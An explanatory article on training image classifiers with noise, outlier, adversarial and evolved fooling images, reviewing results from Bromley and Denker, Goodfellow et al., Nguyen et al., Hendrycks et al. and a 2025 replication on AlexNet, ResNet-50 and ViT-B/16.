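# Training image classifiers on spoof, fooling and adversarial images

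## What it means to train a classifier on false images

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or the common diseases of apple leaves. Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of pictures whose classes they know. Some developers add false images to the training set, meaning pictures that show none of the classes or that somebody made to pass for something they are not. Examples include random noise, doctored photographs, pictures of masks held up to a camera, and the output of AI image generators. The developers want the model to reject such pictures once it is in use, or still classify them correctly.

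Whether training on false images works depends a good deal on how the developer labels them.

### How an ordinary classifier learns

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and horse. For each picture the network computes three scores, one per class, which can be any numbers at all. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

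$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, and dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. The classifier names "cat" with a confidence of 66%, where confidence means the probability it assigns to the class it names.

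Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.42. If the same photograph were labelled "dog", it would be 1.42. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and goes through the whole collection many times. The labelled data and the loss are its only information about what the developer wanted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise describes supervised learning as an algorithm minimising a loss on labelled data.

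Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%. A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and horse must therefore divide the full 100% among those three, even when the image is television static. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, calls this limitation structural. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. If the static scores −4 for cat, −6 for dog and −7 for horse, all far below what a real animal would get, softmax still gives cat a probability of 84%.

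One remedy changes the classifier's outputs and keeps the same training images. Each class gets its own yes-or-no probability, computed only from its own score, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. With the same three scores, every class then gets a probability below 2%. Shah tested this on a five-class apple leaf classifier by measuring how well its outputs separated leaves from photographs of cars. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen car looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen leaf, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Softmax confidence scored 0.48, and the separate outputs scored 0.75. This is a real gain for a small change, but many cars are still mistaken for leaves.

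### Confidence far from any training image

Classifiers are often confident that static belongs to a particular class. Having to choose a class does not explain this confidence, because a classifier could give cat, dog and horse a third each, which would be a sensible answer for static and still add up to 100%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network that read handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%.

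Classifiers probably give confident labels to unrecognisable images because most of them only draw boundaries between classes. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and photographs of cats, dogs and horses fill small patches of that space. Training rewards a network for separating the patches, but the boundaries it draws also divide up the rest of the space, so the "cat" region includes a vast area with no cats in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, offered this as their leading hypothesis for why they could evolve unrecognisable pictures that networks labelled with near-certainty. A point deep inside the cat region, far from any boundary, can get a high cat probability however little it resembles a cat.

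*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common family, can be highly confident about images far from any they were trained on. These networks are named after a simple unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, an image whose pixel values are all multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the score with the largest slope pulls away from the others without limit,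 and softmax turns the widening gap into a probability that approaches 100%. If the three scores grow as 2, 1 and 0.1 times the factor, cat gets 66% at a factor of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale a real image up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover images. But their experiments suggest that classifiers can still be overconfident when pixel values are limited. They scaled up random noise until ordinary classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the allowed range. On each of the four datasets, the classifiers still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

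Other designs do better here, such as a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored points and gives the classes more even probabilities when the input is far from all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 0% for one on the same kind of noise. But they also found that such units handle ordinary variation in pictures poorly, and that variation is most of what a classifier faces. Nguyen and colleagues hoped generative models would do better, because they also estimate how probable the image itself is and could give less weight to the classification of an improbable one. Later work cited by Shah weakens that hope, since it found that deep generative models gave unfamiliar data an unusually high likelihood. Many developers therefore keep the ordinary network and try to teach it about regions with no training data by adding images there.

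### Three kinds of false image

The simplest false images are those that a person would place in none of the classes, such as noise or, for a digit classifier, a badly cropped character. Goodfellow and colleagues call these inputs "rubbish". A fooling image is a rubbish image that has been optimised step by step until a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence.

An adversarial example is a false image made by slightly changing a real one to make a classifier mislabel it, usually with a limit on how much any pixel can change. A person still recognizes the dog in an altered photo of a dog.

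Some false images are imitations. A printed face, a silicone mask and a moulded fingerprint all copy a real person's features, and an AI-generated photograph copies the look of a photograph. What they show may be entirely accurate. A good print of Alice's face looks like Alice, even though Alice isn't there. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

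Some attacks fit more than one of these categories. NIST describes printed spectacle frames, designed by optimisation, that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Like a mask, the frames let the wearer impersonate someone, but they do so by altering the image of a real face, as an adversarial example does.

### Four ways to label them

Noise has no correct class among cat, dog and horse, so the developer has to invent an answer for it. The older solution is to add a fourth output, "none of these", and give that label to every meaningless image in the training set. Training then rewards the model for moving probability into the fourth output whenever a picture resembles those images. But the new class has boundaries like any other, so a new kind of meaningless image can still be classified as a cat. Nguyen and colleagues met this problem when they gave fooling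 images a class of their own. A more elaborate construction can do better, at least in theory. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a specially designed extra class, a ReLU network shifts its confidence from the original classes to the extra one as inputs move far from the training data.

Alternatively, the developer can keep three outputs and set the target for a rubbish image to one third for each class. The loss is then the average of the three negative logarithms. An output of 98%, 1% and 1% gives a loss of 3.08, while an even split gives the minimum, 1.10. This training rewards low confidence on rubbish images, but someone must still choose a confidence threshold below which the system rejects a picture. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018)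 applied this target to collections of unrelated data, hoping that what the model learned would carry over to outliers it had not been trained on.

The effects of training on one kind of false image carry over to other images to varying degrees. Hein and colleagues trained a ten-class object classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when shown smoothed noise. Its average confidence on fresh noise of the same type fell from 82.5% to 10%, which is an exactly even spread. On photographs of classrooms, which also show none of the ten objects, it fell only from 73.8% to 73.5%, so what the classifier had learned was specific to noise.

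Shah's leaf experiment compares the extra class with the even spread. Both versions trained on the same 1,600 unrelated photographs and on none of the car or flower images in the test sets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the even spread scored 0.87 for cars and 0.83 for flowers, while the extra class was nearly perfect on both. I would not conclude from this that the extra class is the better label.

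The two models also differed in other ways. Shah trained the extra-class model from general-purpose weights, with separate yes-or-no outputs, but made the even-spread model by adjusting an already trained leaf classifier. No one searched for images that would fool either model.

An altered image still has a correct class, so the developer can keep the original label. Suppose an attacker changes a dog photograph so that the classifier rates it 90% cat and 8% dog. With the label still at "dog", the loss is 2.53, and training pushes the dog probability back up. This is adversarial training, which NIST defines as adding adversarial examples "with their correct labels". Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points, which is safe only while the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. This training rewards the model for ignoring the alteration,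 not for detecting it, so even a model that performs perfectly in training will classify a tampered photograph correctly without flagging it.

If a developer labelled a printed photograph of a phone's owner with the owner's name, a face-unlocking system such as Apple's Face ID would learn to unlock for the print. Developers therefore usually train a detector, a classifier that labels images only as real or fake, regardless of what they show. Training rewards any clue that separates the two classes, including an unreliable one, which researchers call a shortcut. If every fake in the training set came from the same printer, the detector could rely on faint banding in the ink, and it might then accept a print from a different printer as real.

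### Names for the practice

"Spoofing" usually names the attack. In computer security as a whole, it means passing for someone else by falsifying data. In biometrics, where the formal term is "presentation attack", it means showing a sensor a copy of a person's trait. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), uses "anti-spoofing" for the countermeasures and treats "liveness detection", the search for signs of a living body, as one branch of presentation attack detection.

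A search for "spoof training" will miss most of the relevant research because each community uses its own terms. Researchers who work on rubbish and unfamiliar inputs write about anomaly, novelty, open-set or out-of-distribution detection, which are similar enough that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers them together. Those who study altered images use the term "adversarial training". For AI-generated images, *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses "forensic detection".

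### What "true" and "false" mean here

Here, "true" and "false" describe a label about what an image contains or where it came from. A face detector's "real" label means that a living face is in front of the sensor, but doesn't identify the person. *UiAs* (2026) describes a system that probes faces with radio waves and sound to decide only whether they are live or spoofed. A separate module matches the face to an account, and an impostor in a mask must get past both.

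In work on AI-generated images, the label indicates how the image was made. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) reports on a competition with two tasks, telling real images from synthetic ones and identifying the model that produced each synthetic one. Neither task involves judging whether the scene in the picture happened. The test material in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels, shows the difference. It has four groups of posts, which pair human-made or AI-generated images with true or false claims. Both human-made groups include pictures credited to the Associated Press, and a perfect detector would mark all of these "real", even those posted with false claims.

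Some researchers deliberately treat whether an image is AI-generated and whether it is false as one question. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) is a test set of 600 AI-generated images that contain claims, such as fake receipts, certificates and official notices. It counts every synthetic image as untrustworthy evidence, though it acknowledges that AI-generated images don't always contain false information and other images aren't always truthful. This simplification would be a poor rule for illustrations, but it is reasonable for receipts, since a generated receipt is worthless as proof of purchase even if the sum on it is right.

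Intent is even harder to detect. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) points out that an image generated as satire may look exactly like one designed to mislead, in which case no label based on the pixels alone can separate them. The same problem arises with people at a biometric sensor. The ISO/IEC standard defines a presentation attack by its goal of interfering with the system, but notes that detection cannot infer the person's intent. Someone who merely uses the sensor incorrectly can look the same to the system as an attacker.

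## Teaching digit readers and object classifiers to reject rubbish

In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) studied how to get a digit reader to reject images that it should not read. Rejecting an image means naming no digit and leaving the item to a person or another machine.

### Badly cut digits

The system around a digit reader feeds it a lot of rubbish. A ZIP code arrives as one picture of several digits, which may touch, overlap or break into separate strokes, and the system has to cut the picture up before a network can read it. *Image Segmentation and Recognition* (Denker and Burges, 1992) describes a ZIP code reader built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It cuts the picture into small cells, joins neighbouring cells into candidate segments, and runs every segment through a neural network that scores the ten digits.

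Their example is a handwritten 35133 in which the top stroke of the 5 has come loose and touches the 1 after it. The system makes 11 segments, and the correct reading uses five of them. The others include a 5 without its top and two 3s stuck together. Another is the loose stroke joined to the 1, which makes a good 7, so the system could also read the code as 35733. People prefer 35133 because they can see that the topless 5 is a poor one. Softmax discards this information. If the topless segment is a digit at all, it is almost certainly a 5, so softmax gives 5 a probability near 100%.

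Denker and Burges fixed this mainly by comparing the scores of whole readings without first forcing each segment's ten probabilities to add up to 1. They also added a junk category, since the picture might not show a ZIP code. The junk output had a fixed score of −0.8, on a scale where the digit scores normally ran from −1 to +1, so training could make junk the highest score only by lowering all ten digit scores below it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such a constant extra output as the traditional defence against rubbish.

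The false 7 is awkward to train on because anyone who saw the segment alone would call it a 7. It is a mistake in this picture, so training lowers its score for 7. Denker and Burges relied on genuine 7s in other pictures to raise the score again, and expected the classifier to end up giving such shapes a somewhat less than 100% probability of being a 7.

Their pricing shows why a postal service would care about rejection. The customer pays $1 for every percent of the mail read correctly and charges $10 for every percent misread, while rejected mail costs nothing. At these prices, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 91% likely to be right. Denker and Burges tried the new system on 1,000 ZIP codes from envelopes that the Postal Service's own machines had failed to read. When the thresholds were set so that the old and new systems each read 600 correctly, the old one misread 18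 and the new one 14. That comparison covers the whole redesign, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the junk category.

Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer that read hand-printed English, had the same trouble with wrongly grouped pen strokes. In *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition*, Yaeger, Lyon and Webb (1996) trained its network on these wrong groups as well as on real characters. The network's outputs did not have to add up to 1, so the target for a wrong group could be zero for every character.

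They limited this training. Each time a wrong group came up, it had a 5% chance of being used early in training, rising to 30% by the end, and its error was weighted at a fifth to a half of a real character's. They were cautious because a single vertical stroke may be a piece of a larger letter, but it may also be an I or a 1, and training on too many such pieces would teach the network to reject real I's and 1's. Even so, the network got slightly worse at reading single characters. They report that it got much better at reading whole words, but give no separate figure for the gain.

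A US patent, *Character recognition method employing non-character recognizer*, describes a small network with one more output than there are digits. The network's non-digit training images include some that leave every digit output below its threshold and others that push one above it. Including images of the second kind makes sense because the network has little to learn from images it already rejects.

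### Training on pure noise

Unlike a badly cut 5, the noise images that Goodfellow and colleagues used didn't resemble any digit, but their digit network still got 98% of them wrong. The researchers drew each image's 784 pixels independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such an image lies about 28 units (the square root of 784) from a blank one. A digit image, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, could only lie that far away if every pixel were solid ink. Goodfellow and colleagues blame the errors on this distance, an effect that Hein and colleagues later proved for ReLU networks.

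Their other networks fit the explanation fairly well. Softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, erred on 59.8% of the noise images with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the problem does not require a deep network. Giving the deeper network a separate yes-or-no output for each digit lowered its error rate to 68%. The radial basis function network made no errors, which also fits, since its confidence falls with distance. A network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images.

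The false positives were also unevenly spread across classes. The digit network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network classified about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes. But Goodfellow and colleagues could still produce a chosen class deliberately. For a given noise image, they calculated which way to change each pixel to raise the probability of that class, then moved the pixels a little in that direction. This single step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. Aeroplanes were the hardest at 24.7%, so an attacker would need about four attempts on average to produce one.

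They then trained a digit network on noise. Its error rate on plain noise fell to zero, but changing the noise by one gradient step was enough to fool it again. Training on noise did not noticeably change accuracy on real digits, although training on adversarial examples had improved it.

As in the smoothed-noise experiment by Hein and colleagues, the network had probably learned to spot one particular kind of noise. Independent random pixels have very regular statistics, which a network can detect without learning anything about what a digit is. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* describes the same failure with photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich added noise to training images and trained the classifier to reject the results. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

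### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with real pictures. Their method, outlier exposure, takes a classifier that somebody has already trained and continues the training with two streams of images. One stream is the usual labelled data, and the other is a large, varied collection of photographs that have nothing to do with the task. For a labelled image $x$ of class $y$, an unrelated image $x'$ and $K$ classes, the loss is

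$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_k(x')$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, the second is the loss for the even-spread target, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images so that accuracy on the original task would hardly change.

If a ten-class classifier gives an unrelated photograph a probability of 0.91 for "frog" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, the negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.09 and 4.61. The average over the ten classes is (0.09 + 9 × 4.61) / 10, or 4.15, and nearly all of that comes from the nine small probabilities. An even spread of 0.1 each gives 2.30, the lowest possible average.

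The slope of this term with respect to any class's score is that class's probability minus one tenth. The slope is +0.81 for "frog" and −0.09 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the frog score a lot and raises the other nine slightly, and the slopes shrink to zero as the probabilities become equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on several kinds of outlier left out of its training, such as noise, coloured blobs, textures and scenes. They set the rejection threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, then counted how many legitimate images the classifier wrongly rejected. The table gives the average rate of these false alarms.

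| Images the classifier sorts | Source of the unrelated images | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (10 digits) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% |
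| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These are large improvements, but not all of the resulting systems are usable. When set to catch 95% of outliers, the CIFAR-100 classifier still rejects more than a third of the photographs it should accept.

The classifier's error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the unrelated images from the start of training, the error rate fell to 4.26% and the false alarm rate to 6.15%, so the main reason to add the outliers late is to save computing time.

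The house-number classifier is the closest one here to the digit readers of the 1990s. Its unrelated training images were photographs from the web, yet it also became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters. False alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on letters. Training on noise had not improved rejection of other kinds of images in this way. However, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the hardest letters from the test, such as "O" and "l", because they can look like numbers, and a reader of real street signs would encounter those letters all the time.

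They also tried the extra class, which detected outliers less well than the even spread, even with the same kind of training. In Shah's less controlled comparison on apple leaves, the extra class did better, so it makes sense for a developer to test both.

### Which unrelated images to use

Outlier exposure depends heavily on which outliers are used, and their variety matters more than their number. In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and then 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. They scored it by average precision, which is 100% when the classifier ranks every outlier as more suspicious than every legitimate image. The scores were 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, and adding more classes after that barely helped. In the main experiment, which used images from the web as outliers, the average score was 90.5%. They needed only about 50,000 of the 80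 million available images to get nearly the full benefit.

Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped, presumably because ten kinds of object cover too little of the range of outliers the classifier might encounter.

The averages also hide how much the improvement varied with the type of image. The Places365 classifier learned to reject house numbers perfectly, but on 69 kinds of scene outside its classes, false alarms went from 87.3% to 87.5%. Its training outliers came from ImageNet, which is organised mostly around objects, and evidently did little to help it tell one kind of scene from another. The CIFAR-100 classifier also improved little on CIFAR-10 photographs, where false alarms fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. The two collections have no class in common, but some of their classes are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

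Choosing outliers that closely resemble the real classes may involve a trade-off. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, it did better on the hardest test images but slightly worse on noise.

Training on photographs also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will reject static. The Tiny ImageNet classifier's false alarm rate fell from 63.6% to 0.4% on photographs of scenes, but only from 51.7% to 49.0% on images whose pixels each took one of two values at random. Gaussian noise was also difficult, partly because the standard suspicion score uses only the highest probability and so misses some of what the network has learned about noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored images by how evenly the probabilities were spread across all the classes, the chance that a noise image scored as more suspicious than a legitimate one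 rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, with no further training.

### Generated outliers

Trying to generate what may be the best outliers, those both varied and close to the real classes, worked badly in 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method in which a generator learns to make images near the classifier's boundaries while the classifier learns to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real photographs lowered it to 11.8%. The method's inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues did not, which better reflects real use but puts the method at a disadvantage.

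Image generators have improved a lot since then, and most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes several of these methods. Dream-OOD samples from unlikely regions of the space that links a generator's pictures to their text descriptions. BOOD takes the internal representation of a real training image, changes it until it crosses one of the classifier's boundaries, and uses the diffusion model to turn the result into a picture.

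Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer the diffusion model with the classifier itself. They begin with a text prompt for one of the real classes, such as "hen", so that the picture starts out close to that class. At each step they push it in a direction that makes it less familiar to the classifier. One measure of familiarity is the energy, which they calculate from the raw scores:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

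A softmax probability depends only on the gaps between the scores, while the energy also depends on how high they are. A cat photograph with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and horse has an energy of −2.42. Static with scores of −4, −6 and −7 has an energy of +3.83, even though its softmax probability for cat is 84%. Raising the energy therefore makes a picture less like anything the classifier was trained to recognise. For a second batch of pictures, Gao and colleagues instead increase each new picture's distance, measured inside the network, from its neighbours among the training images.

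The results are mostly hens with distorted combs, feathers or claws. Gao and colleagues deliberately vary the strength of the push, because pictures too close to real hens are indistinguishable from them, while those too far away are so easy to reject that the classifier learns only a loose boundary.

They generated 23,000 such pictures for a classifier of 100 ImageNet classes. They added a small network that uses the energy to decide whether a picture is an outlier, so their training, unlike the 2018 method, doesn't require even class probabilities. Their percentages are not comparable with those in the table above because they report the opposite kind of error, which is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of legitimate images through.

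Before training on the generated pictures, 48.68% of the outliers got through. Training cut this to 30.82% and lowered accuracy on the original classes from 87.64% to 87.16%. The headline result of about 17.7% also depended on a new way of scoring images at test time, which combines the energy with the distance from the training images, so 30.82% is the figure to use for judging the generated pictures themselves. The best earlier method in the comparison, NCIS, let 33.89% through, so the better outliers brought a real but modest improvement.

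The new scoring is also hard to use in a camera that must accept or reject one picture at a time. The weight of each of its two parts depends on how a whole set of test images compares with a set of legitimate ones, and the camera has no such test set.

The generator's weaknesses also limit the outliers it can produce. When tested on close-up textures as outliers, Dream-OOD let through 53.99% and BOOD 51.88%. An older method that creates outliers as internal representations instead of pictures let through 8.98%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to Stable Diffusion, which struggles to produce pictures with the features of those textures. Their own method also uses Stable Diffusion but, with the help of the new scoring, let through 19.51%.

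*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) also brings back the extra class, here for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. A detector can miss an unfamiliar object by treating it as background, which is a worse mistake on a road than giving it the wrong name. The method uses Stable Diffusion to create unfamiliar objects and an existing detection model to annotate them. It then trains the street detector to find these objects and put them all in one additional class, while still naming the familiar ones.

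## Fooling images added as an extra class

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on photographs that happen to lie outside its classes. An attacker can instead search for pictures that a particular network gets wrong. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues built such a search, collected the fooling images it produced, and trained new networks to assign them to an extra class. This worked for a classifier of photographs, at least against the same search, but failed for a classifier of handwritten digits.

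### How to evolve a fooling image

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes candidates at random and keeps those that score best. An image's score for a class was the probability that the network gave to that class. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered a copy and ran the copy through the network. The copy replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher, so an altered "lizard" could become the new "starfish". The algorithm needed only the network's outputs, not its weights.

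Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. The first, called direct encoding, is a list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Every picture begins as random noise. When the program alters a picture, each value has a 10% chance of changing, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations.

The second encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Running it once for every pixel produces the whole image. Its units are simple functions such as sines and bell curves. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical position through a sine makes it repeat from top to bottom. Evolution alters the network's connections, weights and functions, so one change can affect the entire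 image.

CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder have used them to produce pictures of objects by choosing which pictures will "breed", and an ImageNet classifier often gives these pictures labels similar to the visitors' own. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would also produce recognisable pictures, but people could not recognise most of the results.

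Both encodings easily fooled LeNet, the digit reader, with a median confidence of 99.99% by generation 200. The network for photographs was AlexNet, which sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After 5,000 generations, the CPPN pictures had a median confidence of 88.11%, about the same as the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to real photographs it classified correctly. The directly encoded pictures had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although they reached 99% for 45 classes.

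The falling mutation rate may explain part of that weak result. By generation 14,000, each alteration changed on average only about one of the 196,608 numbers, so the search was barely changing the images.

Many of the CPPN pictures contained some features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Features like these were enough for a high score, even though the pictures didn't show the object itself.

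### Retraining on the results

Fooling images belong to none of the original classes, so *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) suggests putting them in one new class, or in several if they fall into natural groups. Nguyen and colleagues used one class throughout, reasoning that any picture that fools a network is a fooling image, whichever network it fooled.

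In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune trained a first network on the normal data and evolved CPPN pictures that fooled it. They added these pictures to the data as class *n* + 1 and trained a second network on the result. They then tested the second network by evolving new pictures against it, because a network could easily memorise the old pictures and still be fooled by new ones.

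Half of the added images came from the first generation of each evolutionary run and half from the last, so the extra class contained both ordinary CPPN patterns and highly optimised ones.

For digits, they began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there were examples of each digit, and added 1,000 more for each new network until they had 15 networks, counting the original. By then, 19,000 of the 79,000 training images were fooling images, and evolution still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The median confidence was 97.42% for the second network. It dropped to 72.52% for the fourth and 76.13% for the seventh, but was at least 98.62% from the eighth onwards. The retrained networks classified real digits about as well as the original, with error rates between 0.83% and 1.01%, compared with 0.94%.

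Adding a fooling class worked much better for photographs than for digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as the 1,300 or so photographs in a normal class. Median confidence on newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on the original test photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without the sevenfold excess of fooling images did not prevent fooling. For digits, a similar excess made no difference.

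Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible because a digit is only a few strokes on a plain background, and the CPPN pictures evolved for the digit classifier also contained strokes. A photograph has textures and lighting that a CPPN's handful of sines and bell curves will rarely reproduce.

They checked what the new ImageNet network had learned by showing it 70 CPPN pictures from PicBreeder that were unlike those in its training set. It put 45 of them (64%) in the extra class. This supports their explanation, since the network had evidently learned something common to CPPN pictures in general. But people had bred the PicBreeder pictures until they could recognise objects in them, so the network was rejecting a style of drawing, whether or not the drawing showed anything. It might not have put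 a fooling image in another style in the extra class. The same paper describes a third way to make fooling images, which follows the network's gradient from a nearly uniform picture to 99.99% confidence, but they tested the retrained network only on new CPPN pictures.

### Three networks in 2025

Ankit Gupta, Christoph Adami and Emily Dolson repeated the experiment in 2025 on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a much deeper network of the same general family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and processes an image as a grid of small patches.

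They also introduced a simpler search, with no population or breeding. It starts with a black canvas and a target class, then repeatedly changes one random pixel and keeps the change only if the network's probability for the target class rises. On average the search changed between 1.2% and 3.6% of the pixels, depending on the network, so the final images were mostly black.

ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool this way. Its median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 queries (pictures shown to the network) and eventually reached 99.6%. On LeNet, the search reached 99.68% with about an eighth as many queries as the older methods, though it had to change 21% of the pixels.

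Gupta, Adami and Dolson retrained each network with a 1,001st class, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. They adjusted only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into class scores. Within ten passes through the data, the networks were as accurate on ordinary photographs as before. The table gives each network's mean confidence over all 1,000 target classes in searches run against it before and after retraining.

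| Network | CPPN evolution | Direct-encoding evolution, extended run | One-pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.74% → 71.39% | 93.76% → 92.43% | 75.42% → 78.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.44% → 55.04% | 71.52% → 16.06% | 79.53% → 82.47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.10% → 65.67% | 99.13% → 99.89% | 99.41% → 99.99% |

Retraining gave strong protection in only one of the nine cases, ResNet-50 against direct-encoding evolution. In that case, the median fell further than the mean, from 79.5% to 2.6%. In the other eight cases, the mean moved by less than six percentage points, and it rose in five of them.

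The one-pixel search had three times as many queries against the retrained networks, so its slightly higher scores in the last column don't mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Retraining slowed the search, which would matter to an attacker who had to pay for each query or was cut off after a few thousand. But with enough queries, the search fooled all three networks again.

ResNet-50's one success is also weaker than it looks, because fooling images still existed after retraining and direct-encoding evolution failed to find them. The one-pixel search did find some, and the direct encoding could have represented them too, since they are grids of pixel values. Evolution may also have missed existing fooling images in 2014, when it did badly with the direct encoding on AlexNet. In the 2025 replication, an extended run raised AlexNet's mean confidence on directly encoded images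 from 37.83% to 93.76%.

### Retraining one layer or all of them

Both studies used AlexNet, evolved images with CPPNs, and added an extra class of about 10,000 fooling images. Retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% in the 2014 study, but cut the mean only from 76.74% to 71.39% in the 2025 study. The use of a median in one study and a mean in the other can't explain a gap this large.

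One possible explanation is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, while the 2025 team changed only the last layer. The sevenfold excess of fooling images in 2014 is another, since Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining failed without it. It is less likely, though, because the 2025 team's class of 10,000 fooling images was also far larger than ImageNet's usual 1,300 per class. Unless that team balanced the classes during training, both networks were trained with a similar excess.

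The last layer calculates the score for class $k$ as

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce from picture $x$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset for class $k$. Retraining the last layer changes the weights and offsets and adds a new set for the extra class, but $\phi$ stays the same. If a nearly black picture and a photograph of a fountain produce the same $\phi$, any last layer will give them the same scores, so retraining that layer cannot separate them. An attacker doesn't need an exact match, and only has to bring the black picture's numbers close enough to those of real fountains.

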